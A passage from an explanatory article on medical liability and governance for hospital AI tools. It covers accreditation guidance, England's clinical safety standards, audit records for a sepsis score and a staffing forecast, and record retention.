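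Increasing doctors' liability may sometimes make them less cautious about AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which a doctor may use AI too little at intermediate levels of liability because she fears a claim. At high levels, she may use it too much because liability gives the AI company a stronger reason to make the software accurate. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to be careful about using doctors' liability to control how much they rely on AI.

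The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, took a different approach in guidance it published with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance asks hospitals to:

- set up policies and a governance structure for AI
- protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where appropriate
- secure their data
- monitor the quality of each tool
- report safety events confidentially
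- assess risks and bias
- train staff

The guidance covers operational tools as well as clinical ones, including staffing forecasts, which device law probably excludes. It is voluntary and does not specify who should pay for an injury. But it makes the hospital responsible for maintenance, and a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

These approaches can be combined. The vendor should answer for defects it knew about or failed to test for. The hospital should answer for checking the tool on its own patients, setting the staffing rule and giving reviewers enough time. The clinician should answer for her judgement about the patient, given the time and information she had. Contracts can move the cost between the vendor and the hospital, but they should not make the patient's claim harder to pursue.

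### Who signs off in England

Two clinical safety standards in England assign part of this work before anyone uses the software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the system. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who oversees a hazard log and a safety case. The log lists ways the system could harm patients and what the organisation has done about each. The safety case gives the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital that builds its own software may have to meet both standards.

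The officer's approval means a named clinician has reviewed the risks. It doesn't transfer liability for every later decision to that clinician, and senior managers still have to provide the people and time the safety work requires.

Whether the standards cover a planning tool depends largely on whether it can influence patients' care in real time or close to it. Software that suggests a bed for a particular patient, like the Kettering prototype, probably qualifies. A forecast of total demand is harder to place, because it affects patients only through later decisions about beds and staff. A forecast used to set tonight's staffing can still contribute to an injury within hours, so a hospital would be wise to keep a hazard log for it whether or not the standards apply. One entry could cover the risk that the forecast runs too low at 22:00, as it did in the London demonstration, and name the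 person who checks for this each month.

### What a record must hold

An investigator can only reconstruct either failure if the hospital recorded what people knew at the time.

| What to record | The sepsis score | The staffing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Output and uncertainty shown | 15%, with the time and any missing data | 12 admissions, with the range of 8 to 16 |
| Model version | Version and alert threshold in use | Version and date of the last update |
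| Recipient | Who opened the score, and when | Who received the forecast, and when |
| Action | Examination, tests and treatment | Nurses requested, called and found |
| Reason for an override | "Fluids risky with heart failure; lactate normal, repeat in two hours" | "No nurse accepted the shift" |
| Staff available | Alerts waiting and patients per nurse | Planned and actual nurses for each hour |

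The record should preserve what appeared on the screen, because a score that changes every 15 minutes may look very different by the time anyone investigates. In the sepsis case, the record should also include staffing, so that an investigator who sees that the doctor dismissed an alert can also see that 30 others were waiting for her.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of such a record. The diagnostic software it describes logs each question it answers, the patient data it used, the probability of every option and the rule it applied. A reviewer can remove a test result and run the case again to see whether the answer changes. In a study of 546 past emergency admissions, the researchers traced each of four confident but wrong diagnoses to a single imaging report. These methods explain what the software did, but a hospital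 would still have to record how its staff responded.

Some doctors worry that such records will be used against them. One interviewee in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) was concerned that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation could affect their liability. A hasty note can hurt a doctor in court, but the tool may log the alert anyway, and without a written reason the doctor has only her memory to explain why she rejected it. Sokol advises clinicians to have grounds other than the software's output for accepting or rejecting its advice, and to write them down. This applies equally to a doctor who follows an alert, because "the system recommended it" doesn't show that she considered the patient.

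The hospital may also need to keep the record much longer than the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act. In England, an adult usually has three years to start a claim, from the injury or from when they learned of it, and a child usually has until age 21. A hospital that deletes the record after six months may have no evidence left when a claim arrives, which could hurt the patient, the doctor or the hospital.
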